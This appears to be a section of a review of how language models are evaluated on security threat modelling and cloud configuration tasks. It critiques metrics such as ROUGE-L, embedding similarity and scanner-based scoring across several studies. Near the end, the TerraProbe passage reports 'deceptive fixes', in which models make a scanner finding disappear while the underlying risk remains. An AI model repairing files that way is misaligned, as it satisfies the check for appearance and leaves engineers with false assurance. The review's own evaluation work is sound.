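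Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse with examples, and its score fell by half when it had both examples and diagram code. Munshi and colleagues attribute the decline of compact models to more frequent hallucination, meaning invented content, when they get additional context. Coverage scores can't establish this, because they reflect missed items but not invented ones. Diagram code alone slightly raised all of Haiku's zero-shot coverage scores. The decline came with the examples, and a small model might have struggled with the longer prompt or copied from the examples instead of analysing the new system.

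### ROUGE-L and semantic similarity

Munshi and colleagues also compare the text of the models' answers with the experts' text. One of their measures, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with other words allowed in between. If *L* is the length of that sequence, then:

- *R* = *L* ÷ number of words in the experts' text
- *P* = *L* ÷ number of words in the model's text
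- ROUGE-L = (1 + *β*²) × *R* × *P* ÷ (*R* + *β*² × *P*)

The researchers set *β* to 1.2, which gives somewhat more weight to *R* than to *P*. They multiply the result by 100.

A short example shows the weakness of this measure. Suppose the experts wrote "The storage bucket allows public read access to user images", where a bucket is a storage area on AWS. Two models give these answers:

| Model's answer | Words shared in order | ROUGE-L | Same finding? |
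|---|---|---|---|
| The storage bucket blocks public read access to user images | 9 of 10 | 90 | No, the opposite |
| Anyone on the internet can view pictures that customers upload | 1 of 10 | 10 | Yes |

The wrong answer scores nine times as high as the right one.

Semantic similarity is meant to capture meaning even where the words differ. A separate language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors:

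- similarity = *E*(*X*) · *E*(*Y*) ÷ (‖*E*(*X*)‖ × ‖*E*(*Y*)‖)

Here *E*(*X*) and *E*(*Y*) are the embeddings of the experts' text and the model's text. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means the texts have no similarity by this measure.

This measure should treat "pictures" and "images" as close in meaning, but texts about the same subject can also score as close when they disagree. Two sentences about the same storage, one saying that it allows public access and the other that it blocks public access, would probably score high because they share a subject and differ in one word. Average similarity ranged from 0.585 to 0.825 across the six models and four conditions. Interpreting those figures requires knowing how similar the experts' threat models for two different AWS systems are. If threat models for unrelated systems typically scored 0.7, a model's score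 of 0.8 would be unimpressive.

The format of the answers may also raise the scores. Given only the IaC and no examples, GPT-4.1 scored 74.4 on ROUGE-L. Two people who described the same risks independently would rarely share that many words in the same order. The experts' and the models' threat models are both in JSON, which labels each piece of information with a field name. If the comparison includes those names, part of the agreement comes from the shared template.

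Munshi and colleagues interpret Claude 3.7 Sonnet's high semantic similarity and lower ROUGE-L as a sign that it captured the experts' meaning in different words, but this fits only the zero-shot results. With three examples, it had the highest ROUGE-L scores of any model, 79.4 without diagram code and 83.7 with it, so it was also using more of the experts' wording than the other models.

Different models also lead on the text scores and the coverage scores. Given the IaC and three examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than GPT-4.1 on ROUGE-L (79.4 to 77.0) and semantic similarity (0.825 to 0.799). GPT-4.1 scored higher on CWE coverage (34.8% to 26.9%) and AWS service coverage (50.2% to 46.0%). The paper calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet's threat models the most "semantically sophisticated", but the similarity score measures only how closely a text resembles the reference, so it does not show that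 the analysis was more sophisticated.

### When text scores and a judge disagree

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling*, a master's thesis by Batista (2025), provides more direct evidence that text scores can mislead. Batista built a reference list of 17 threats to SUNDIAL, a web application for managing sustainability data, and had three language models produce STRIDE threat models from a description of the application. Batista scored the threat models with ROUGE-L, BERTScore (which compares embeddings), and a language model as a judge.

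The judge marked each answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Consistency with the reference list counted for 30% of the total and technical plausibility for 10%. The other three criteria, worth 20% each, were whether the answer covered the same targets, the same weaknesses and the same attack methods as the reference list. The judge marked each criterion eight times, and Batista averaged the marks. The table shows the results for spoofing threats, averaged over three runs with the initial prompt.

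| Model | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.192 | 0.251 | 3.02 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 0.177 | 0.231 | 4.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 0.130 | 0.211 | 3.77 |

For spoofing, both text measures ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro first, while the judge ranked it last. With this prompt, ROUGE-L ranked it first and the judge ranked it last in four of the six STRIDE categories.

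The judge was itself Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a bias toward its own writing can't explain the low marks. The evidence is limited because it comes from one application and three runs, and some ROUGE-L differences are about as small as the variation between runs. Batista thinks ROUGE-L and BERTScore may be unsuitable for this task, and the results support that view.

In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro warned that attackers could trick employees into revealing their passwords, or exploit an unspecified flaw in the server that handles remote access. The judge marked down threats like these, which would fit almost any company and matched the reference poorly. The model also warned that an attacker could intercept the email link that completes a login, a risk specific to SUNDIAL that Batista had listed too.

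Models give generic answers partly because of how they are prompted. One of Batista's prompts gave the models six generic threats to avoid and a series of reasoning steps to follow. This prompt produced the best results in most categories, but no model consistently matched the reference across all six categories under any prompt.

### What an expert's list can decide

Batista's method can also penalize a model for a valid threat that the expert left out, because under the consistency criterion every threat should be a variation of one on the reference list. The password threat could be an example, since employees may well fall for such an attack. ACSE-Eval's coverage formula has the opposite fault because it ignores every extra threat, valid or invented.

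Neither method determines whether an unlisted threat is real. An expert would have to check each one, which is the kind of work an automated benchmark is supposed to avoid.

Two lists can contain the same threat but disagree on its category. Batista found that all three models often put threats in different STRIDE categories from the reference. The reference lists SUNDIAL's long-lasting login tokens as an elevation-of-privilege risk, but an analyst who thinks mainly about stolen tokens could reasonably call it spoofing. A category-by-category comparison may count such a threat as missing from one category and unsupported in another.

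Munshi and colleagues say they used structured rubrics to reduce subjectivity, and call for automated measures that better reflect reasoning quality. Rubrics can make scoring more consistent, but a threat that both engineers missed would still be absent from the reference model. It would also help to know how well one security engineer's list covers another's. The best AWS service score, 56.0%, would look strong if a second expert reached 60% but weak if that expert reached 95%.

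Other researchers use known vulnerabilities as the ground truth so that they don't depend entirely on an expert's list. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), for example, uses vulnerabilities from production systems.

### How realistic the scenarios are

The title of the ACSE-Eval paper refers to "real-world cloud infrastructure", and the paper's scenarios partly fit that description. Their code worked when the engineers deployed it, and they combine several services, as real cloud systems do. But engineers and AI agents created them for a dataset, so they lack the exceptions, abandoned services and hurried changes that accumulate over years of use. *ThreatForest*, which reports tests on seven sample applications, acknowledges that real production systems are usually larger, contain old components and often span several cloud providers.

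Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to build the data may also have biased the results. Code written with a model's help may be tidier and more conventional than code from a busy company, which could make it easier for other models to analyse. Related models could also gain an advantage on the text measures if any of Claude's phrasing reached the reference threat models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest semantic similarity in three of the four conditions, but Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest in all four, so any family advantage was too small to make up for a weaker model. Security engineers wrote the threat models, which also reduces the risk but does not remove the possible effect on the code.

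To make the published scenarios less useful to attackers, Munshi and colleagues left out files needed to deploy the systems and described threats only at a high level. This precaution is sensible, but outside researchers can't rerun the deployments without supplying the missing files. High-level reference threats are also easier to match with generic answers, such as a warning that storage might be exposed.

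Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on AWS alone may limit how far the results apply to other providers, such as Microsoft's Azure, and to systems that combine several. They propose adding other providers in later versions. General ideas such as least privilege (giving each part only the permissions it needs) carry over between providers, but the details of permissions and default settings often don't. A model could know the AWS rules well and still misjudge an equivalent system elsewhere, so the scores are evidence only about AWS threat modelling.

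They also acknowledge that the scenarios are static snapshots, while real systems change. Suppose an engineer opens the image storage to the public for a test and forgets to close it. A snapshot taken before the change doesn't contain the misconfiguration, and one taken afterwards doesn't show that the setting was meant to be temporary. A reviewer with both snapshots could see that the running system no longer matches its approved design. The researchers want future datasets to include this kind of drift.

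A model working from a snapshot also can't get answers to questions about the system. An engineer reviewing the image service could ask whether users are supposed to see each other's pictures, and the answer would determine whether open access is a flaw or intended. Munshi and colleagues suggest that future research should study models that discuss a system with an analyst, which would let evaluators test whether a model asks the right questions.

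### No newer scores for ACSE-Eval

The six models that Munshi and colleagues tested on ACSE-Eval all date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, before the models that saturated Cybench or completed AISI's cyber ranges. There appear to be no published results for newer models. Current models may do much better, but we can't infer how much better from progress on exploitation tasks.

Later studies do not provide updated scores for ACSE-Eval's six models. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) compares general models with versions adapted to security work, but tests only whether they can assign STRIDE categories to six threats they are given. *ThreatForest* covers the broader task of generating threats for cloud applications, but it uses prompts tuned to one model and does not compare providers.

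*ThreatForest* also does not solve the problem of false alarms. A panel of language models scored its output, and another check was designed to challenge their verdicts. The paper acknowledges that such judges can share blind spots with the model that wrote the threats, and it does not separately measure how often the system invents threats. A new run of ACSE-Eval with current models would also need to measure this, because the best STRIDE score is already within 1.3 points of the maximum, so further gains in coverage would reveal little.

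## Threat models checked against known vulnerabilities and human analysts

ACSE-Eval can't detect a threat that its experts overlooked. Researchers have tried two other answer keys: the known flaws of deliberately insecure applications, and threat models written by several people with different levels of experience. Both reduce reliance on one expert's list, but a threat missing from every list is still hard to score.

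### ThreMoLIA on two insecure applications

In May 2026, Adamov and colleagues tested ThreMoLIA, their own threat-modelling tool, on two deliberately vulnerable applications, which are training software built with known flaws. AzureGoat, a system on Microsoft's cloud platform Azure, has 7 known vulnerabilities in the test, including web flaws and misconfigurations. VulnBank, a banking application, has 63, including 10 in its AI customer support.

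ThreMoLIA stores threat catalogues, such as STRIDE and OWASP's lists for web applications and language models. It adds material from these catalogues and the design documents to a prompt, and GPT-5 generates the threats. Another automated step checks the output. The researchers compared ThreMoLIA with the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a diagram using a fixed library rather than a language model.

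Both tools received architecture diagrams, data flow diagrams and descriptions, but not the list of vulnerabilities. In some of the VulnBank tests, ThreMoLIA received one or two additional pieces of project documentation. The paper calls these tests "one-shot" and "two-shot", but in ACSE-Eval those terms refer to worked examples.

| Application | Tool and input | Vulnerabilities covered | Coverage |
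|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA, no extra documents | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 57.1% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, no extra documents | 46 of 63 | 73.0% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, one addition | 54 of 63 | 85.7% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, two additions | 52 of 63 | 82.5% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, last two results merged | 58 of 63 | 92.1% |
| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 | 55.6% |

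An expert marked a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that would let an attacker exploit it. For the image service, the threat "users can obtain links to pictures they do not own" would clearly cover the missing ownership check. A strict expert might reject "access control on the storage may be weak", while a lenient one might accept it for several vulnerabilities.

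Adamov and colleagues do not say whether the expert was independent of the project or knew which tool had produced each threat. They built one of the two tools, so a second rater who did not know the source of each threat would have made the comparison more convincing.

### How much of the gap comes from the language model

On AzureGoat, both tools covered the storage and identity misconfigurations, so the result is no evidence that the language model is better at finding risky cloud settings. Microsoft's tool missed three web flaws, one of which lets a user reach someone else's data, much like the missing ownership check in the image service. The test is also very small, and each vulnerability changes the score by 14 percentage points.

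The fairest comparison on VulnBank is with ThreMoLIA run without extra documents, because Microsoft's tool did not receive them. ThreMoLIA then covered 46 of the 63 vulnerabilities, and Microsoft's tool covered 35. Microsoft's tool missed all 10 flaws in the AI customer support, while ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered them all. On the other 53 vulnerabilities, ThreMoLIA without extra documents covered at least 36, against 35 for Microsoft's tool, so the AI flaws could account for nearly all of ThreMoLIA's lead.

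That part of the lead may come from the catalogues rather than GPT-5's reasoning. ThreMoLIA's catalogues include several on threats to AI systems, and somebody could add similar entries to a rule-based tool. Testing GPT-5 without the catalogues would have helped separate the two effects.

With the extra documents, ThreMoLIA also did better on conventional flaws. Its merged result covers 48 of the 53, which is 13 more than Microsoft's tool. But merging two tests gives ThreMoLIA more chances to find each vulnerability. Including AI flaws, the test with one addition covered 54 vulnerabilities, the test with two covered 52, and together they covered 58. With the second addition, ThreMoLIA found 4 new vulnerabilities but missed 6 that it had found with only the first.

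The researchers also ran ThreMoLIA three times in each configuration and aggregated the results without explaining how. If a vulnerability counted whenever any run found it, the scores resemble pass@3 in a CTF test and overstate what an engineer would get from a single run. They ran Microsoft's tool once per application, which was enough because its output is deterministic.

### Anticipating a flaw and detecting one

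Neither tool saw the applications' code. If VulnBank's developers repaired a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another user's browser, the data flow diagram might not change, and ThreMoLIA would probably still list the same threat. For flaws like this, coverage measures whether a tool can anticipate what might go wrong in this kind of system, but not whether it can tell a vulnerable system from a repaired one.

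The ability to anticipate threats is still worth testing. The original proposal for the tool, *ThreMoLIA* (2025), recommends threat modelling during architecture and design, so that architects can use the resulting mitigations to improve the system. There may be no code to inspect at that stage.

Generic answers also score well, because training applications tend to contain well-known flaws, and a checklist of common web problems would cover many of them. Microsoft's tool works somewhat like such a checklist and covered more than half of the vulnerabilities in both applications. It therefore provides a baseline that ACSE-Eval lacks, and ThreMoLIA's margin over that baseline is more informative than its raw coverage.

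Renaming the applications may not have stopped GPT-5 from drawing on memory, because a model that had read about VulnBank could still recognise a bank with AI customer support from its description. Testing on new applications with unpublished flaws would be a stronger safeguard.

### Threats with no matching vulnerability

Adamov and colleagues are right not to count unmatched threats as errors. It is reasonable to ask whether users of the image service can overwrite each other's pictures, even if a check turns out to prevent it.

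An unmatched threat isn't necessarily valid, though. It is an error if it targets a database the system doesn't have or depends on a connection missing from the diagram. Adamov and colleagues rely on ThreMoLIA's automated checking step to remove such errors, but they leave the evaluation of that step to a later paper. They also don't report how many threats the tool produced in total to cover 58 vulnerabilities.

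Deciding which threats are real takes time even for trained people. In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) designed an experiment on this task in which half the threats are genuine and half are fabricated. One fabricated threat is that an attacker without an account can submit code to a GitHub repository. The researchers consider this plausible-sounding claim false because the repository's owner can set rules that block such changes.

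Researchers can use fabricated threats to count false positives without a complete list of valid threats. Mbaka and Tuma planned to test people this way, giving some of them advice from GPT-3.5. They expected participants who trusted the model's first answer to accept more false threats. The same materials could test whether a model's own checking step rejects threats that don't apply.

### Several human baselines

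Van Landuyt, Mollaeefar and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, compared tools with people rather than with known vulnerabilities. They built four baselines to represent the work of novice and expert threat modellers on two applications that use biometric authentication, and evaluated 56 threat models from six tools.

An example shows why one baseline is not enough. Suppose an expert lists 10 threats to the image service, a novice lists 8, and 5 threats are on both lists. A tool that finds exactly the novice's 8 threats has these recall scores:

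- against the novice's list: 8 ÷ 8 = 100%
- against the expert's list: 5 ÷ 10 = 50%
- against the combined list of 13 threats: 8 ÷ 13 = 62%

A study with only the novice's list would call the tool perfect. Several lists also show how much people differ from each other.

The tools' threats were somewhat similar to those in the human baselines, but Van Landuyt and colleagues describe the tools' relative performance as low, and the tools were particularly weak at finding expert-level threats. Differences between tools depended about equally on the prompting approach and the underlying model's reasoning ability, so a tool's score is a poor measure of its model's security knowledge. The study also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

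The researchers matched threats automatically by comparing embeddings. This made it practical to score all 56 threat models the same way, but it has the same weaknesses as the semantic similarity measure in ACSE-Eval. Experts may also describe threats in more specific language than novices, so some of the apparent weakness on expert-level threats could come from wording.

The two studies set different tasks, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with ThreMoLIA's high coverage. Adamov and colleagues tested whether a tool predicted flaws common enough to appear in training software, with a person judging the matches. Van Landuyt and colleagues used software to compare tools' output with the threats people had listed for two complex applications. A tool could do well on common flaws and still miss the unusual threats that an expert would notice. The studies also used different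 models, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the task.

### Disagreement that is not error

Human baselines are incomplete too. In a 2015 study of people using STRIDE, Scandariato and colleagues found that the method was time-consuming and that its users tended to miss threats.

People and models can also disagree because they assess a system from different points of view. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the Carleton University study of 5G threats, includes a threat from a malicious component in the core of the network. The reference answer was written from the phone user's point of view and listed only information disclosure. The models answered differently, which the paper attributes to their taking the component's point of view. A test that specified whose losses count would remove this ambiguity.

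Another disagreement in the same study looks more like a failure by the models. Nearly all of them classified eavesdropping on a connection inside the network only as information disclosure, while the reference also included spoofing and tampering. An attacker could use what they overheard to do further damage, so models that consider only the first consequence may underestimate a threat. But STRIDE doesn't specify whether later consequences belong to the original threat, and another human analyst might have left them out.

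Even a large sample of generated threats may not show whether a tool finds most of the threats experts find, or whether its threats apply to the system. Grofsky (2025) compared more than 8,000 threats from AegisShield, a tool based on generative AI, with 243 expert threats from 15 case studies. The generated threats were similar in meaning to the experts' threats, and the similarity was statistically significant. This means the similarity is unlikely to be due to chance, but the tool could still have missed many of the experts' threats. AegisShield also linked 85.4% of its threats to ATT&CK techniques, but a threat can match a known technique without applying to the system being analyzed.

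Some evaluators replace human judges with models. In *ThreatForest*, a judge from a different model family agreed with the original panel to within one level of the scoring scale on 97.6% of graded judgements. For yes-or-no judgements of whether an attack technique fitted, Cohen's kappa was 0.70. This agreement is good evidence that the scores don't depend on one model family's biases, but it doesn't rule out errors that both families share.

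### Whether people can use the threats

A description of a real threat may still not help the engineer who has to respond to it. In the workshop presentation *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and other members of the team behind the biometric study propose that a useful description identifies the design flaw and suggests a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and is specific to the system.

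Their examples come from ChatGPT and from STRIDE-GPT, a threat-modelling tool built on language models. One of the better descriptions explains that an attacker could use stolen facial data to identify a user or to train a system that impersonates them. They wrote that others were "mindlessly repeating common security knowledge". STRIDE-GPT listed logging login attempts as a threat, although logging is a remedy. A generous rater could match that item to a real repudiation threat, which would raise the tool's recall.

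Earlier threat-modelling tools had the same problem. Researchers at Carleton University examined reports from such tools in work presented at a usable-security conference in 2024, and concluded that the reports lacked the actionable information people need to make decisions with high confidence.

A polished report can also hide poor analysis. Shostack + Friends, a blog on threat modelling, criticises a published example of a language model's threat model as outdated and just credible enough to convince a non-expert. Part of its objection is that the answer started with assets and attackers instead of asking what the team was building. Other practitioners may accept that starting point, but the risk of misleading non-experts applies to any study that measures quality by inexperienced users' opinions.

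The best evidence on adoption concerns methods for modelling threats to AI systems, not language models that write threat models. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three such methods to a small company's system that turns customer emails into market reports. Seven members of its development team then rated the methods.

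The team gave ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own software, the highest ratings on every measure, including effort. Effort matters for a system of this size, with 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities, which would give 166 questions under the STRIDE scheme used for the image service. The team wanted checklists, short training sessions and a connection to the ticketing system they already used.

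The methods' coverage was incomplete despite high ratings. ThreatFinderAI addressed 4 of the 9 applicable categories in OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications. None of the three methods found supply-chain risks or the danger of giving a model too much freedom to act. The developers had read a report on the results but had not used the methods themselves, so their ratings are first impressions from one company.

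People can also misjudge what helps them. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, asked 98 students to sort real threats from fabricated ones. Participants found data flow diagrams more useful when they also had sequence diagrams, which show the order of messages between parts of a system. But when they had both, the data flow diagrams had no significant effect on how well they identified the real threats. People could misjudge a language model's advice in the same way, so a study of its usefulness should measure their decisions as well as their opinions.

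### Turning a design finding into a test

If an engineer could turn each threat into a test, running those tests on the finished system would supply some of the missing evidence. Tools already attempt this. For example, *STRIDE-GPT* can generate test cases from the threats it identifies. But a test case is useful only if it targets a part of the system that exists and checks for the weakness in question.

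In *Towards Leveraging LLMs to Generate Abstract Penetration Test Cases from Software Architecture* (March 2026), Jafari, Sharma and colleagues examined whether models could write abstract penetration test cases from a design alone. Such a test case states which components to examine, what threat to look for and how an attacker might reach the target, without specifying tools or an exploit. For the image service, a test case might be to check whether one user can obtain another user's picture through the web server.

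The researchers gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro the architectures of a factory maintenance system, a power grid and a bank. For each architecture, the models had to write one test case for each of five weaknesses in authorisation and access control, so each model wrote 15 under each prompting condition. A test case counted as correct if it followed the required format, referred only to parts of the given architecture and matched the intended weakness. It counted as useful if it gave an architect or a penetration tester reasonable guidance.

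| Worked examples in the prompt | Model | Correct | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5.2 | 9 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| None | Gemini 3 Pro | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| One | GPT-5.2 | 11 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| One | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Several | GPT-5.2 | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Several | Gemini 3 Pro | 6 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

The paper's headline figures, 86% correct and 93% useful, come from the best of the six combinations. Across all 90 test cases, 67% of answers were correct and 78% useful. Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers fell from 13 to 6 when it received several examples instead of one, so the result depends heavily on the prompt. Some errors were basic, such as inventing components or naming the wrong ones.

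At least 11 of the 90 test cases were rated useful but not correct. A description with the wrong security property can still draw attention to a critical part of the design, but the raters may also have set a low bar for usefulness. The final scores combined a set from practitioners involved in the study with a set that GPT-5.2 produced and the practitioners reviewed. GPT-5.2 was therefore scoring some of its own output, although the human review limits the effect of any bias.

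Jafari and colleagues told the models which five weaknesses to examine, so the study does not test whether a model can discover which weaknesses matter. The researchers also had no running systems to try the test cases on. They note that checking a test case's format does not establish that the test case is sound or that anyone could exploit the weakness.

Running the tests would help show which of the unmatched threats in ThreMoLIA's output are real. If a test on VulnBank showed that one customer could read another's records, that threat would be real even if it was not on the original list. A negative result would be less informative, because it would rule out only the attack route tested. Some threats, such as an administrator misusing legitimate access, have no practical test, so a person would still have to judge them.

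## Tests of cloud and service configuration

Testing for a missing ownership check requires a running system, but a program can detect public storage by reading a configuration file. In some configuration tests, a model has to find risky settings in an existing system, and in others it has to write safe settings for a new one. A model may be better at one task than the other. For example, it could recognise public storage as a risk when reviewing a file but still leave storage public when writing one.

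### Finding faulty settings

An early test, *LLM-Based Misconfiguration Detection for AWS Serverless Computing* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, November 2024), evaluated SlsDetector, a detailed prompt that takes a model through five kinds of check on the configuration of serverless applications. In these applications, the cloud provider runs the customer's code and manages the servers. The researchers collected 58 configuration files with real errors, injected errors into 26 correct files and kept another 26 error-free. The 110 files contained 4,416 parameters, of which 308 were wrong.

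With GPT-4o, SlsDetector had a recall of 88.18% and a precision of 72.88%, compared with 65.00% and 51.65% when the researchers simply asked GPT-4o whether a file contained misconfigurations. The difference was largest for errors in entries that depend on each other. GPT-4o found 38 of these 39 errors with SlsDetector, but only 7 on average with the simple question. It could evidently find these errors, but usually did so only when the prompt told it to check for them.

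SlsDetector wrongly flagged only 2.48% of the correct parameters, but that was still almost one false alarm per file. Many of the configuration errors have little to do with security. The paper's main example is an unsupported entry that stopped an application from deploying and took 26 people almost five years to resolve. The results are therefore better evidence of GPT-4o's ability to find invalid settings than of its ability to find dangerous ones.

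Permission policies are a more direct test of security knowledge. AWS allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it, so the effect of each rule depends on the others. For example, if one rule permits access to everything and another forbids access to everything except two folders, only those two folders are accessible.

In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) tested models on 587 AWS policies. Each model explained a policy in plain language and then, in a new conversation, rebuilt the policy from the explanation alone. A program checked whether any request would get a different result under the two policies. This check is exact and doesn't require an expert's list. The model also predicted whether the original policy would allow or deny 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed.

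Models with built-in reasoning predicted 59.1% to 67.9% of the outcomes correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Yet Grok 3, which made the best predictions, rebuilt 93.7% of the policies exactly. It may have done so by restating the rules one at a time, without working out their combined effect, which a reviewer needs to know.

The researchers also used embeddings to compare each explanation with a second one that the model wrote from the rebuilt policy. The similarity was between 90.7% and 96.0% for every reasoning model, although the share of exact rebuilds ranged from 36.0% to 93.7%. Two explanations can therefore score as almost identical even when the policies grant different access. The semantic similarity scores in ACSE-Eval have the same weakness.

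People find these policies difficult too. In a user study by Vatsa and colleagues, participants were right 39% of the time on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change, and 93% of the time with a tool that summarised which requests the policy allowed.

In *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing*, Ghorab and Saied (2026) trained models to detect misconfigurations in GitHub files for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. They labelled a file as misconfigured if any of three existing scanners, which check settings against fixed rules, flagged it. They hope that language models will find problems the rules miss, but their test can't measure this, because if a model found a real problem that all three scanners had missed, it would count as a false alarm.

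### Scanners as the scoring oracle

Most tests of whether models can write safe settings use scanners to score the result. The alternative is to compare a model's file with a correct one, which requires a precise statement of what the file should do. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 loose descriptions of 47 permission policies. Most of the policies GPT-4 wrote allowed some requests that the original denied and denied others that the original allowed. It did better in most cases when given structured descriptions, so vague instructions probably caused much of the mismatch.

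A scanner needs no reference file, but the result depends on which scanner the researchers choose. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (August 2026), Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz had seven models write files for 17 AWS tasks in Terraform, a widely used IaC language. With detailed security instructions, 92.5% of Claude Opus 4's valid files passed the Trivy scanner, but only 23.1% passed the Checkov scanner.

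The scanners' results differ partly because their criteria for passing differ. A file passed Trivy if it had no findings of medium or higher severity, but it failed Checkov if it broke any rule. The two Checkov rules that files broke most often require storage to send event notifications and to keep copies in a second region. Neither omission lets an attacker in, so a file that fails Checkov isn't necessarily dangerous.

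The instructions also had a large effect. When the prompt didn't mention security, none of Claude Opus 4's files passed Checkov and only four passed Trivy. The most detailed prompts listed the scanners' rule numbers and the settings they require, so the high Trivy score mainly shows that the model could follow a checklist.

Repair tests combine both abilities, because the model has to understand a fault and write a safe replacement. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick on 70 faulty files. A repair passed if Checkov could read the file, no longer reported the targeted problem and reported no new ones. The two Claude models repaired all 20 Kubernetes files under every prompt, but the 50 Terraform files were harder.

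| Prompt for the Terraform files | Repairs that passed |
|---|---|
| Fix the security misconfiguration | 44% to 50% |
| Fix this rule violation in this resource | 32% to 42% |
| The same, with Checkov's report on failed attempts and two more tries | 68% to 92% |

Surprisingly, naming the fault lowered the score. Chauhan suggests this is partly because many files contain several faulty resources, and the test checks each rule across the whole file. A model could repair the resource it was told to repair and still fail because another resource broke the same rule. The last row shows that feedback helps, but the feedback came from Checkov, the scanner that also determined the score. The improvement is therefore good evidence that models can learn to satisfy Checkov, but weaker evidence that they understand the risk.

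A repair can remove a scanner's finding without removing the risk. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) call this a deceptive fix, though the term doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite removed the targeted Checkov finding in 83.3% of 96 repairs, but only 10.4% of the repaired files had no findings at all. Requiring no findings is a harsh standard, since the prompt told the model to leave unrelated resources alone.

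The researchers then compared Terraform's planned changes before and after each repair, and people judged whether the repair had met the rule's purpose. They classed 71.4% of Gemini's repairs to real-world files as deceptive, but only 14 of the 68 files reached this comparison. The rates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were similar.

Sources also disagree about what some of these repairs were supposed to fix. Nine of the deceptive fixes involve a rule that Alsaid and colleagues describe as a check for overly broad permissions. Vargas and colleagues list the same rule number as a check that a network logs its traffic. If Vargas and colleagues are right, a repair that turned on logging did what the rule required, and the broad permission was a separate problem. The general warning still holds, but the 71.4% figure is unreliable.

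### A comparison with human-written files

A count of scanner findings in model-written files is hard to interpret without a comparable count for human-written files. *Compared to What?* (Shaw, August 2026) addresses this with GenIaC-SecBench, which has 60 simple tasks that use one service and 40 complex tasks that combine several. Nine models in 12 configurations, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced 1,196 files. The scanners Checkov, Trivy and KICS examined these files and 634 human-written ones from public collections.

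The main measure is vulnerability density:

- density = findings from all three scanners ÷ resources declared in the file

A resource is one item that the file creates, such as a storage area or a server. Dividing the number of findings by the number of resources matters because a model that writes more code gives the scanners more to flag. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most critical and high-severity findings partly because it wrote so much code. The small model Phi-3 had the fewest findings, but it produced almost no usable resources and had the highest rate per resource.

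Density also falls as files grow. Human-written files with one resource averaged 4.51 findings per resource, compared with 1.10 for files with 20 or more. Shaw therefore compared files of similar size and found that every configuration had between 3.21 and 3.87 times the density of human-written files. The ratio was 4.9 for files with one resource and 1.4 for the largest files, where the difference was not statistically significant.

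The human files are not answers to the same tasks, and many are curated examples. Most of the generated files also could not have been deployed as written, since only 27% to 35% of the leading models' files passed a basic validity check. Vargas and colleagues avoided this problem by scanning only valid files.

Counting errors may also have inflated the gap. The software counted an average of 0.90 resources per generated file for CloudFormation, AWS's own IaC format, and 1.15 for Kubernetes. Shaw acknowledges that the software missed resources in these formats and warns against comparing formats. But an undercount could also affect the main result, because it raises a file's density and groups it with the smallest files, where the reported gap is widest.

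Even among the Terraform files, for which the count is most reliable, the generated files averaged 4.60 findings per resource, compared with 2.75 for the human-written ones. The generated files were also about ten times as large, which should have lowered their density of findings. The models therefore probably produced more flagged settings than people did, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

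### Prompts that asked for insecure settings

The first version of Shaw's paper said that the prompts described only what a system should do. Chauhan then reproduced the results from the published data and found that most prompts also specified a security setting. One prompt asked for a server with a public address and an open port for remote login, so a model that followed it received security findings for doing so.

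Shaw confirmed the problem, classified the prompts again and published both sets of labels.

| What the prompt asked for | Prompts, Shaw | Density relative to human files | Prompts, Chauhan | Density relative to human files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insecure setting | 52 | 3.72 times | 49 | 3.73 times |
| A protective setting | 33 | 2.39 times | 41 | 3.38 times |
| Only a function | 15 | 4.01 times | 10 | 2.50 times |
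| All prompts | 100 | 3.50 times | 100 | 3.50 times |

The benchmark lacks construct validity as a test of whether models choose safe settings by default. Such a test needs prompts that leave the choice to the model, and at most 15 of the 100 do. The two sets of labels also give very different results for those few prompts. Among the simple tasks, prompts that asked for insecure settings produced 73.2% of all findings by Shaw's labels and 84.1% by Chauhan's.

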